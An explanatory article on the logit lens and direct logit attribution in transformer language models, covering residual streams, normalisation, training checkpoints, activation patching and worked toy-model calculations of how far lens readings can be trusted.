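# The Logit Lens Across Training: Reading Residual Streams, Attention Outputs and MLP Outputs, and How Far to Trust the Readings

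## How a transformer turns text into a prediction

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that turn the text into vectors (lists of numbers) and update them step by step to produce a prediction. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, passes a vector from the middle of the stack through the model's own output layer to convert it into scores for possible next pieces of text. Researchers use it on finished models and on copies saved during training to see at what depth, and at what stage of training, a prediction forms. How far to trust these scores depends on how the model computes the vectors.

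### From a token to the final hidden state

A transformer's tokenizer first splits a prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", into tokens, which are units of text from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually take one token and rarer ones several. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and BLOOM has over 250,000 (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*).

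An embedding matrix holds one learned vector for each vocabulary token, and the model looks up the vector of every token in the prompt. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. Every hidden state in a model has the same length. In Pythia, a family of research models, that length is 512 numbers in the smallest model and 5,120 in the largest.

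Each layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP. The attention block consists of attention heads, components that copy information from earlier token positions and add a vector to the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position i as

head output at i = Σ a(i, j) · h(j) · W, summed over all positions j up to and including i.

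Here h(j) is the hidden state at position j, W is a learned matrix belonging to the head, and the attention weights a(i, j) are positive numbers that sum to one. The head recomputes the weights for each prompt, using two other learned matrices to measure how well the hidden state at i matches the one at j. Those two matrices determine which positions the head copies from, and W determines what it copies. The sum excludes positions after i because these are "decoder-only" transformers, which work strictly from left to right. In the example, a head at the final token "of" can copy information from "Tower", but no head at "Tower" can copy anything from "of". Many experiments look at the last position because it is the only one with access to the whole prompt.

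The MLP, or feed-forward part of the layer, works on one token position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that expands it, typically to four times its length, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the "neurons"), and multiplies by a second matrix that brings the result back to the original length. Then the layer adds this vector to the residual stream as well. Leaving out the position, the whole layer is

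h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output.

Both blocks work on a rescaled copy of the stream. The stream itself changes only by addition, and applying the formula from the first layer to the last therefore gives a plain sum:

final hidden state = token embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs.

The residual-stream picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Whatever a head or MLP adds stays there unless a later component adds its negative. The paper reports hints that some heads and neurons do this, clearing out what earlier ones added. A hidden state at layer 10 therefore differs from the final one only by what the remaining layers add or cancel, and the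 logit lens treats it as if it were final. Because the stream is a sum of these additions, we can also ask how much each head or MLP contributed to a given token's score.

Model families differ in a way the formula does not show. In most models the two blocks run in sequence, so the MLP's input already includes what attention has just added. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a typical example, a LLaMA-based model called Gaperon with 32 such layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. To gain speed, other models run attention and MLP in parallel on the same hidden state and add both results at once. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that the parallel arrangement raised throughput by 15% in an earlier codebase, with comparable loss early in training. Pythia uses this arrangement, and Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight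 LLMs*, found it in a more recent model, Cohere's Tiny Aya. The final hidden state is a sum either way, but an MLP in a parallel model can respond only to attention outputs from earlier layers, not to the one from its own layer. The MLP at layer 12 therefore has a slightly different position in a Pythia model than in a LLaMA model.

A few recent models depart from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of large Chinese open-weight models, describes a residual stream with several vectors at each position. Before each block, a small matrix combines these vectors into one input. After the block, a second matrix spreads the output back across the vectors, and a third blends the existing vectors with each other. A contribution from layer 5 is therefore blended many times before it reaches the end. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques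 assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to such designs. GPT-2, Pythia and the LLaMA models all have a single stream.

### From the final hidden state to probabilities

Two operations remain after the last layer. The first is the final normalisation, which rescales the hidden state. LayerNorm, the older variant, subtracts the mean of the hidden state's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by one learned number and adds another. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square instead of the standard deviation.

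The divisor in layer normalization depends on the entire hidden state, which affects every reading discussed later. If an attention head adds the same vector in two prompts, it changes the scores less in the prompt where the rest of the hidden state is larger. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) counts this among the obstacles to interpretability, because it makes the effects of components depend on each other, whereas the residual sum alone would keep them separate.

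The second operation multiplies the normalised final hidden state by the unembedding matrix, a learned matrix with one column for each vocabulary token. Each token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its column with the normalised hidden state. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With a vocabulary of only three tokens, the end of the calculation might look like this.

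| Token | Logit | Probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Rome | 2 | 0.11 | 2 |
| London | 1 | 0.04 | 3 |

The model makes a prediction at every position in the prompt, after "Tower" as well as after "of". To write a longer text, it appends one token to the prompt and runs again.

The unembedding matrix scores candidates for the next token. Despite its name, it does not undo the embedding, which represents the current token. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, in which the embedding passes straight to the unembedding matrix. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Some developers nonetheless use the same weights for both matrices ("tied" weights). GPT-2 does this, while Pythia and Llama 3 keep two separate matrices. Qwen3 models have tied weights up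 to 4 billion parameters and separate matrices from 8 billion.

Adding 10 to every logit in the table would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. Many experiments therefore use the logit difference, one token's logit minus another's, which here is 2 for Paris over Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it most among the common measures because each component's addition to the stream changes it roughly additively. By contrast, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. One weakness of the logit difference is that it also rises when only the wrong answer's logit falls.

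Rank is a token's position when the vocabulary is sorted by logit. It is easy to understand, but it changes in jumps. A token's logit can gain steadily on the next-higher one for ten layers without changing the token's rank, then pass it in the eleventh.

To compare two whole distributions, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each token it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and it averages these logarithms using the first distribution as weights. Suppose the model's final output gives Paris and Rome 0.5 each, and a reading from an earlier layer gives Paris 0.25 and Rome 0.75. The divergence of the reading from the output is

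0.5 · log₂(0.5 / 0.25) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5 / 0.75) ≈ 0.50 − 0.29 = 0.21 bits.

Identical distributions give zero. The order matters: with the two distributions swapped, the result is about 0.19 bits.

### Training and checkpoints

All the matrices above start out as random numbers. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token at every position of a large batch of text, and the training program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text, such as the 32 and 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for its two V4 models. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a narrower goal, such as following instructions. The chat model Vicuna, for example, is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA. DeepSeek used a longer process after pretraining. It trained separate specialist models on example answers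 and then by reinforcement learning (reward for successful outputs), and finally trained one model to imitate them all.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. Most developers publish only the last one or a handful, which makes it hard to study how a model changed during training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) provides a suite of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on public data in the same order, with 154 checkpoints for each model. One checkpoint is from initialisation, ten are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest are from every 1,000th step until training ends at about 300 billion tokens. Each step covers about 2 million tokens. The early checkpoints are closer together because much of the change happens early in training.

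Training can alter every weight between one checkpoint and the next, including those in the unembedding matrix. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, measured how far this matrix moves in a version of OLMo-1B, another open research model, that has separate matrices for input and output. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. By step 20,000, the average similarity between a token's unembedding vector and its starting value had dropped to about 0.56, compared with 0.87 for the input embeddings. In Pythia-1B the unembedding matrix moved even faster, with a similarity between successive checkpoints as low as 0.78 early in training. Lopardo and colleagues attribute the larger change in the unembedding matrix than in the input embeddings to its direct connection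 to the training loss.

These figures alone do not show how much the model's computation changed. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged (normalisation aside). The unembedding vectors would all point in new directions, but a reading through the checkpoint's own unembedding matrix would stay the same, while reading the new hidden states through the old matrix would produce nonsense. Training mixes this kind of harmless rearrangement with changes in what the model computes, and the similarity scores cannot distinguish between them.

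### Observing and intervening

The steps so far let a researcher observe the model by running it, saving a hidden state and converting that state into scores. Observation shows what can be extracted from a vector, which may differ from how the later layers use it. To find out how they use it, the researcher has to intervene by changing the vector during the run and seeing what happens to the output.

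Ablation, the simplest intervention, removes or replaces a component's output to see how the model's behaviour changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside the model and may never occur there in normal use. Ablation can understate a component's importance. When researchers disable an attention head that supports the right answer, other heads sometimes partly compensate, and in one experiment that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

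Activation patching is a more targeted way to measure an internal vector's causal effect, by replacing it with the vector from another prompt. The experimenter picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", saves the internal vectors from the first run, and inserts one of them at the matching place in the second. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, that vector carries something about the landmark that the rest of the model uses. Patching a vector from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the right answer. The reverse patch tests whether the original vector was necessary. The two tests can disagree when an answer needs two components together, because restoring only one does nothing, but corrupting either one makes the output worse.

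Lincroft and colleagues built a browser tool that puts observation and patching side by side, and in their own example the two methods give different words. With the Eiffel Tower prompt, the hidden state at "Tower" in layer 20 reads as "France" first and "Paris" only third. Yet when they copied that hidden state into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer, the model's answer changed from Rome to Paris. The patch does not prove that the trace of "Paris" in the reading caused the change, because it copied the entire hidden state, including everything about the Eiffel Tower that the lens does not display.

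Lens readings are also harder to interpret across training. A reading can differ between two checkpoints because the model computes something different, or because training has changed the unembedding matrix and final normalisation that the lens uses, and we need a way to tell these causes apart.

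## Reading the residual stream through the output vocabulary

The logit lens applies a model's last two operations to a hidden state that normally has more layers to pass through. For the hidden state h(l) after layer l, the definition is

lens(l) = W_U · norm(h(l)).

Here norm is the final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is one logit per vocabulary token, as after the last layer.

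Belrose and colleagues derive this formula from the full forward pass. Let u(k) be everything that layer k adds to the residual stream, attention and MLP together. In a model with L layers,

final logits = W_U · norm(h(l) + u(l+1) + u(l+2) + … + u(L)).

This holds exactly for any l, and setting all the later updates to zero gives the lens formula. The lens deletes 36 updates after layer 12 of 48 and none after the last layer, where it gives the model's actual output. Deleting updates also changes the normalisation divisor, which then depends only on h(l), so even the part of the final logits that comes from h(l) can have a different size in the reading.

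Some descriptions of the lens leave out the final normalisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, writes the lens as W_U · h(l). RMSNorm without learned multipliers only divides the vector by a single positive number, so leaving it out changes the tokens' probabilities but not their order. Learned multipliers in the final normalisation can change the order, and so can the mean subtraction in LayerNorm.

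### One reading, step by step

Suppose we want to know how "Paris" scores after layer 20 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". We run the prompt once and save the hidden state at "of" after layer 20. We normalise it with the model's final normalisation, multiply by the unembedding matrix, apply softmax and look up the probability of "Paris". This requires no training, and one run of the model produces the hidden states for every layer and position. In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1,600 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each reading takes about 80 million multiplications.

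The lookup takes some care because a tokenizer usually has several tokens for the same word. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tracked "yes" and "no" through the layers of Llama and Qwen models. For each answer, it summed the probabilities of the capitalised and lower-case versions, with and without a leading space, and for Qwen also the Chinese equivalents. Someone who tracked only the lower-case "yes" could mistake a shift towards "Yes" for a loss of confidence. Answers that take several tokens, such as "Colosseum", are harder to track because a reading at one position scores only the next token, so it shows at most the first piece of the word.

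### A model small enough to check by hand

In this example, the model's residual stream has two numbers and its vocabulary has three tokens, with the unembedding vectors cat (1, 0), dog (0, 1) and car (−1, −1). The hidden state starts at (1, 0). Attention adds (0, 2), and the MLP adds (1, 1). The last three columns use RMSNorm with its learned multipliers set to 1, and the KL divergence compares each reading with the final output.

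| Stage | Hidden state | Raw logits: cat, dog, car | Raw dog − cat | Normalised dog − cat | Probability of dog | KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | 1, 0, −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| After attention | (1, 2) | 1, 2, −3 | +1 | +0.63 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| After MLP | (2, 3) | 2, 3, −5 | +1 | +0.39 | 0.58 | 0 |

Attention switches the top token from cat to dog. The MLP then raises both by the same amount, so the raw difference stays at +1. After normalisation, though, the difference falls, because the hidden state has grown and the divisor with it. Dog's probability drops from 64% to 58% even though the MLP added 1 to its raw logit. An account of this layer could say that the MLP left the preference alone or that it weakened it, depending on which column the writer used. (Passing the added vectors through the lens by themselves answers a different question, about the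 components and not the running total.)

### Choosing what to display

A reading contains tens of thousands of numbers, and a prompt produces one reading for every layer and position. Lincroft and colleagues describe the usual plot as a grid of layers against positions. Each cell shows the most probable token, and its colour shows one other number, such as that token's probability.

The top token is the easiest output to read, but showing it alone discards the most information. A cell looks the same whether the top token leads by 98 percentage points or by one. It also hides tokens that are still rising in rank. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a twelve-layer model processing the sequence A B C A B, where C might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and reach first place only at the end. A grid of top tokens would not show C until then.

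Plotting the final answer's rank at each layer shows how it rises. But the experimenter picks the token with hindsight. If it is the full model's top prediction, its rank at the last layer is 1 by construction, so only the shape of the curve before that is informative. The plot also leaves out other tokens that rose and fell along the way, and the size of the gaps between tokens' scores.

KL divergence compares the whole distribution and likewise reaches zero at the last layer by construction. It can keep falling long after the top token has settled. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found this in protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words. The top prediction was often fixed well before the last layer, and later layers mostly adjusted how confidence was spread over the alternatives. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) used the lens to measure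 KL divergence and the overlap between the top five tokens, and argued that the second half of a language model mainly refines its output distribution. The layer at which a prediction counts as settled can therefore depend on the measure used, even within the same run.

The size of a KL value is hard to judge without a reference point. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) treat each truncated network as a separate model. They estimated the divergence between the readings of adjacent layers in 50 models, using the probabilities of 10,000 texts. The median was 3.0 bits per byte of text, with a standard deviation of 13. The median was 0.40 between a base model and its fine-tuned version, and 2.2 between randomly chosen models. So the readings of adjacent layers typically differ more than the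 outputs of two unrelated models. It seems unlikely that a single layer really has such a large effect, and Kishino and colleagues warn that readings from shallow layers contain substantial noise. Those noisy layers dominate the result when KL is averaged over all layers.

The logit difference is the narrowest display and often the best one for a question about two named tokens. It doesn't show how those tokens compare with the rest of the vocabulary. The logit for "dog" can be 3 higher than the logit for "cat" while both tokens rank near 10,000. The difference can also overshoot its final value, as in the toy model, where the normalised difference reaches 0.63 before ending at 0.39. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes a related drawback when researchers compare part of a model with the whole. The part's logit difference may be larger or smaller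 than the full model's, so the change can be positive or negative, whereas KL divergence is never negative.

Converting logits to probabilities also loses information. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, points out that a component can push an answer's logit far below average with no visible change in the answer's probability, because that probability was already near zero. Choosing between logits and probabilities can change a conclusion. In patching experiments on GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of a sentence's subject looked considerably more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

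### The 2020 study of GPT-2

The first well-known readings come from nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT*, which applied the lens to the 48-layer, 1558M version of GPT-2. The main test text was part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. A reader later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an earlier kind of transformer, had introduced essentially the same technique a few months before the post.

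Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". The next layers gave guesses of the right kind that were usually wrong. After "GPT-3, an", intermediate layers gave "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", they first gave "oreceptor", which completes "autoreceptor", and later the correct "oregressive". Not every guess improved. After "model with 175", the reading went from "million" to a comma, but the text continued with "billion". The model's final answer usually ranked near the top by the middle layers, and the KL divergence from the final output shrank fairly smoothly after the first layer.

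Because GPT-2's embedding and unembedding weights are tied, reading a token's embedding through the lens before any layer has run gives almost all the probability to that token. After a single layer, the input token almost disappeared from the readings. This surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected a gradual change from early layers that resembled the input to late layers that resembled the output. To explain it, nostalgebraist proposed that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space", immediately turning inputs into predictions and then refining them.

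A copying prompt made this more puzzling. The text said "when people say plasma" in its first sentence and repeated the phrase in its second. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low in the readings until the last few layers. If the model had discarded the input, it was unclear where the word came from. Attention may partly explain this. It can copy "plasma" from its earlier position at any layer, so the hidden state that makes the prediction needn't contain the word until a late attention head copies it there.

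Readers then found a flaw in the evidence that the model discards its inputs. The plots showed the KL divergence of each layer's reading from the final output, with the final output as the reference distribution. The input's reading puts nearly all its probability on one token and almost none on the tokens that the final output favours, so its divergence is enormous. Any ordinary spread-out distribution would look much closer to the final output. Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested reversing the comparison, and nostalgebraist did so, using the input as the reference. This in effect measures how probable the input token still is at each layer. The jump after the first layer remained but was far smaller. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000, too low to appear in a list of top tokens but well above the bottom. The first "plasma" in the copying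 prompt was strikingly well preserved, while three commas in the GPT-3 abstract changed in very different ways across the layers. The post's addendum calls the original picture of a jump followed by smooth convergence misleading, since KL divergence doesn't measure distance along a path.

Later work suggests that many of the "early guesses" are common words rather than guesses about the particular sentence. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) grouped top tokens by their frequency in English Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of top tokens were among the ten most frequent in the corpus, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those frequent first-layer tokens had been replaced by the final layer. They interpret the pattern as a sensible default for a model that has not yet gathered any context. But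 they used the tuned lens, which adds a learned map to match each layer's reading to the final output, and such a map would also tend to produce common words when a layer's vector gave it little information about that output. They ran ablations of the tuned lens to address this, but saying that the model guesses "the" is still a stronger claim than saying that "the" is the best available translation of the vector.

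### Why it works at all

Training fits the unembedding matrix only to the final hidden state, so it is not obvious that the matrix should give meaningful readings of earlier ones. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why it might. The first is the residual connection. Each layer only adds to the stream, so a direction that means "dog" at layer 30 will still mean "dog" at layer 31 unless the model has learned to change it.

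The second is weight decay, a standard training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a vector has to move by 1 in some direction, and the weight needed is proportional to the move. The penalty is 1² = 1 if one layer makes the whole move, but 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if ten layers each move it by 0.1. Weight decay therefore pushes training towards many small steps rather than one large one, which keeps neighbouring layers similar.

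Belrose and colleagues found evidence that layers refine the prediction in small steps. If each layer nudges the hidden state towards a better prediction, its update should point against the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the error grows fastest. In Pythia-6.9B, the cosine similarity between update and gradient was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, which is small but much larger than random vectors of the same dimension would give. They also deleted layers one at a time. Only the first was crucial, and removing any other barely raised the model's error. For the rest of the model to keep working after a deletion, adjacent layers must encode information in much the same way.

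A model can still work without a shared basis. nostalgebraist's own counterexample is a model that rotates the vector at every layer before doing anything else. The rotation preserves all the information and later weights can undo it, so the predictions are the same. We can add such a rotation to the toy model by rotating the hidden state (1, 2) by 180 degrees after attention to get (−1, −2), adjusting the MLP's input weights to match, and rotating the vector back before adding the MLP's output. The final state is still (2, 3) and the answer is still dog, but the lens gives car a probability of 89% when applied between the two rotations.

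*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) shows what such a model requires. It proves that in the harmless case described earlier, where every matrix connected to the residual stream is rotated together, a transformer with RMSNorm computes exactly the same function. This is because rotating a vector before or after normalising it gives the same result. To use a different rotation at each block, *SliceGPT* has to insert an extra matrix into the residual connection, a matrix that ordinary transformers don't have. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, also says that all layers, the embeddings and the output matrix must share one rotation for the function to stay exactly the same. The plain residual stream therefore rules out the pure form of the counterexample, though a layer can still learn an update that partly rotates what it receives.

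Early layers seem to rotate their inputs a lot. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) measured how small changes in a layer's input affect its output. Their score is 1 for a layer that only stretches or shrinks these changes along fixed directions, and about 0.016 for one that only rotates them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose from about 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. They attribute the rise to the residual connection, which accounts for more of the layer's response in deeper layers. In OLMo 3 7B, the middle layers averaged 0.95 at random initialization and 0.65 after training, while the late layers went from 0.98 to 0.86.

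These scores measure small disturbances rather than the directions of particular tokens, so they are only indirect evidence about the lens. Still, they suggest that the residual-connection argument holds for late layers but is weak for early ones, and that the architecture gives the layers a common basis, which training partly erodes. In some model families, readings from the early layers fail badly.

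### What a reading means

*Understanding AI from the Inside* says that the lens shows what the model would predict "if computation stopped at that layer", and Lincroft and colleagues introduce it to beginners by asking what the model would choose if it had to commit now. This is literally correct, because cutting off the later layers and attaching the output layer produces exactly the lens reading. But that truncated network is a different model, and nobody trained it to predict anything. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) reads only the last ten layers, explaining that training does not prepare intermediate states for this readout. A poor reading at layer 10 may therefore show only that the output layer can't decode layer 10. It is an additional hypothesis that the full model has a provisional answer at that point, which it would give if interrupted.

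On the second description, the reading is what the model believes at that point. nostalgebraist used the word in quotation marks and cautioned that the lens shows only some of what is going on. Belrose and colleagues object that a rational agent's beliefs shouldn't change in a direction that anyone can predict in advance. Lens readings systematically give some tokens more probability than the final output does, so someone who knew this bias could predict, on average, how an early layer's reading would change. A model might hold beliefs without being rational, but the objection would still count against the common practice of treating a sequence of readings as a mind being changed by evidence. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, also points out that a low score under the lens doesn't mean that the right answer is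 undecodable at that layer, and that many layers may do work other than predicting the next token. A hidden state could therefore contain a belief that the reading doesn't show.

The remaining description, that the reading shows what the vector resembles in output space, follows from the definition of a logit, which is the dot product of the normalised hidden state and a token's unembedding vector, plus any constant offset. "Resembles" is slightly loose because a dot product depends on length as well as angle. The toy model's car vector is 1.41 times as long as the other two, so it gets a more extreme score than they would at the same angle.

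Before they built their tool, Lincroft and colleagues gave the lens to a group of philosophy graduate students, one of whom tried the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" on Llama-3.1-8B. The token "steward" ranked high at several intermediate layers, but the top token at the final layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The hidden state therefore had a large dot product with the vector for "steward" at those intermediate layers. This isn't enough to conclude that the model thought of a stereotype and then suppressed it.

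## Reading attention and MLP outputs separately

The residual stream after layer 20 is the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of 20 attention blocks and 20 MLPs. If "Paris" scores high in a reading of that sum, the reading doesn't show which of the 41 vectors raised the score. *interpreting GPT* mostly didn't address this question, though nostalgebraist examined the contributions of attention and MLP blocks in a follow-up notebook in 2021. To read one component separately, a researcher captures the vector it adds and passes that vector through the output layer.

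### Capture points

Within a layer, a researcher can capture either the residual stream, which is a running total, or an update, which is what one component adds to that total. The table lists the usual capture points in the order a sequential model computes them, with values from the toy model.

| Capture point | Kind of vector | Toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before attention | Running total | (1, 0) |
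| Output of one attention head | Update | part of (0, 2) |
| Attention output | Update | (0, 2) |
| Stream after attention | Running total | (1, 2) |
| MLP output | Update | (1, 1) |
| Stream after the MLP | Running total | (2, 3) |

The names for these points vary. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) call the three running totals resid_pre, resid_mid and resid_post. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) describes a toolkit for Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 that captures four vectors in each layer. These include an "MLP output", which is an update, and a "block output", which is a running total despite its name.

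Confusing a component's output with the residual stream after it can change the conclusion. In the toy model, the MLP output (1, 1) scores cat and dog equally, while the stream after the MLP, (2, 3), scores dog higher. Someone who confused the two would attribute the preference for dog to the MLP, when attention created it.

The architecture also affects what a capture point means. In a parallel model such as Pythia, a researcher can compute the stream after attention, but no component receives that vector, because the MLP works on the same hidden state as attention. Some models, including Gemma 2, normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream. The update is then the normalised vector, and a vector captured before this step never enters the stream in that form. To split such an update into heads, one can keep the extra normalisation's divisor at its value from the run and apply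 it to each head's output.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

The final hidden state is a sum of updates, and multiplying by the unembedding matrix is a linear operation, so each update could go through the matrix separately. The obstacle is the final normalisation, whose divisor depends on the whole sum. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, get around it by fixing the divisor at the value it had in the actual run. Let s be that divisor and u the token's unembedding vector, with the learned multipliers of RMSNorm already included. Then

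logit = (u · embedding) / s + Σ (u · attention output) / s + Σ (u · MLP output) / s,

where the sums run over all layers. Splitting a logit in this way is direct logit attribution. The terms add up exactly to the model's own logit, because s is the number by which the model itself divided. In the toy model s is 2.55, which gives the following (rounding puts some totals off by 0.01).

| Component | cat | dog | car | dog − cat |
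|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (1, 0) | 0.39 | 0 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| Attention (0, 2) | 0 | 0.78 | −0.78 | +0.78 |
| MLP (1, 1) | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.78 | 0 |
| Final logit | 0.78 | 1.18 | −1.96 | +0.39 |

The MLP contributes 0.39 to dog's logit, a third of the final value, but does nothing to favour dog over cat. McGrath and colleagues centre the logits by subtracting the average over the vocabulary, since raising every logit equally changes no probability. Centring doesn't help here because each row of the toy model's logits already averages zero. The MLP's contribution to dog is still positive because the MLP lowers car's logit. Attributing the logit difference avoids this problem when the question is about two particular tokens.

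The attention output can be split further, by head. Implementations usually join the results of all heads and multiply them by one output matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals a sum of separate head outputs, each computed with its own block of the matrix. Each head's output is in turn a sum over the positions from which it copies, so part of a logit can be attributed to one head and one earlier token. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates why this is better than looking at attention weights alone. In its example, two heads copy from the words "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is the name "Yuki". One has an attention weight of 0.30 on those words but contributes about 0 to the logit of "Yuki", while the other has a weight of only 0.08 and contributes 1.3.

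An MLP output splits into neurons, because each neuron multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, passed these fixed vectors through the unembedding matrix and found that many of them favour a recognisable group of related tokens. They concluded that MLPs build predictions largely by promoting such groups. It was an influential early case of reading updates instead of running totals, and it has the limits of any method that follows only the direct path to the output. (The Jacobian lens, which a later section covers, reads neurons by their average effect through the remaining layers.)

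Some blocks add a bias, a constant vector that doesn't depend on the input. An attention block's output bias belongs to no head, so the head outputs sum to the attention output only with that bias added as a separate term. The MLP's bias is already inside the MLP output. The documentation page *transformer lens.HookedTransformer*, for the interpretability library TransformerLens, therefore advises researchers who split attention into heads but keep each MLP whole to leave MLP biases out of the separate bias term. LayerNorm's learned offset adds a fixed amount to each token's logit, and its mean subtraction is linear, so it can apply to each update separately. Baroni and colleagues note that one can fold the offset, the mean subtraction and the learned multipliers into neighbouring weights, which leaves only LayerNorm's division.

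### Choosing a divisor

The toy model's dog − cat difference at each stage depends on whether we recompute the divisor from the running total or use the final one.

| Running total | Divisor computed afresh | Final divisor, 2.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Start (1, 0) | −1.41 | −0.39 |
| After attention (1, 2) | +0.63 | +0.39 |
| After the MLP (2, 3) | +0.39 | +0.39 |

When the divisor is recomputed at each row, the difference again falls at the MLP, but only because the divisor grows from 1.58 to 2.55. With the final divisor used throughout, the MLP leaves the difference unchanged, and the change from one row to the next always equals the attribution of the component between them.

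The fresh divisor is right for finding what the model would output if it stopped at that point, as in an ordinary lens reading. The final divisor is right for finding how much each component contributes to the final logits. Normalising an update by itself discards its size, so this is suitable only for seeing which tokens the update favours. In the toy model, the updates (0, 2) and (0, 0.02) would both give dog a probability of 77%.

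A component's direct effect is how much the output would change if its contribution were missing and all the others stayed as they were. To compute it, one subtracts the component's update from the final hidden state and normalises what is left. Without attention, (2, 3) becomes (2, 1), the divisor falls to 1.58, and dog's logit drops by 0.54, whereas the attribution was 0.78. The MLP's attribution to dog is +0.39, but its direct effect is negative. Subtracting its update, (1, 1), raises dog's logit from 1.18 to 1.26 because the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number.

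Baroni and colleagues measured this gap in GPT-2 Small for the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. Attribution differed from the direct effect by an average of 49% of the effect's typical size across all attention heads (confidence interval 30% to 66%). In a version of the model they fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm, the gap was zero, as it must be algebraically.

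The size of this error depends on what one measures. It equals the score from the rest of the stream multiplied by the change in one over the divisor. The rest of the stream usually gives the correct token a high score, so the error in that token's logit can be large. But it may give two competing tokens similar scores, and then the error in their logit difference is small. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) repeated its lens readings of components with path patching, which alters only the connection between a component and a chosen destination, here the output. The results differed only in magnitude. Direct logit attribution therefore seems safer for finding the most important components than for stating what percentage each one contributed.

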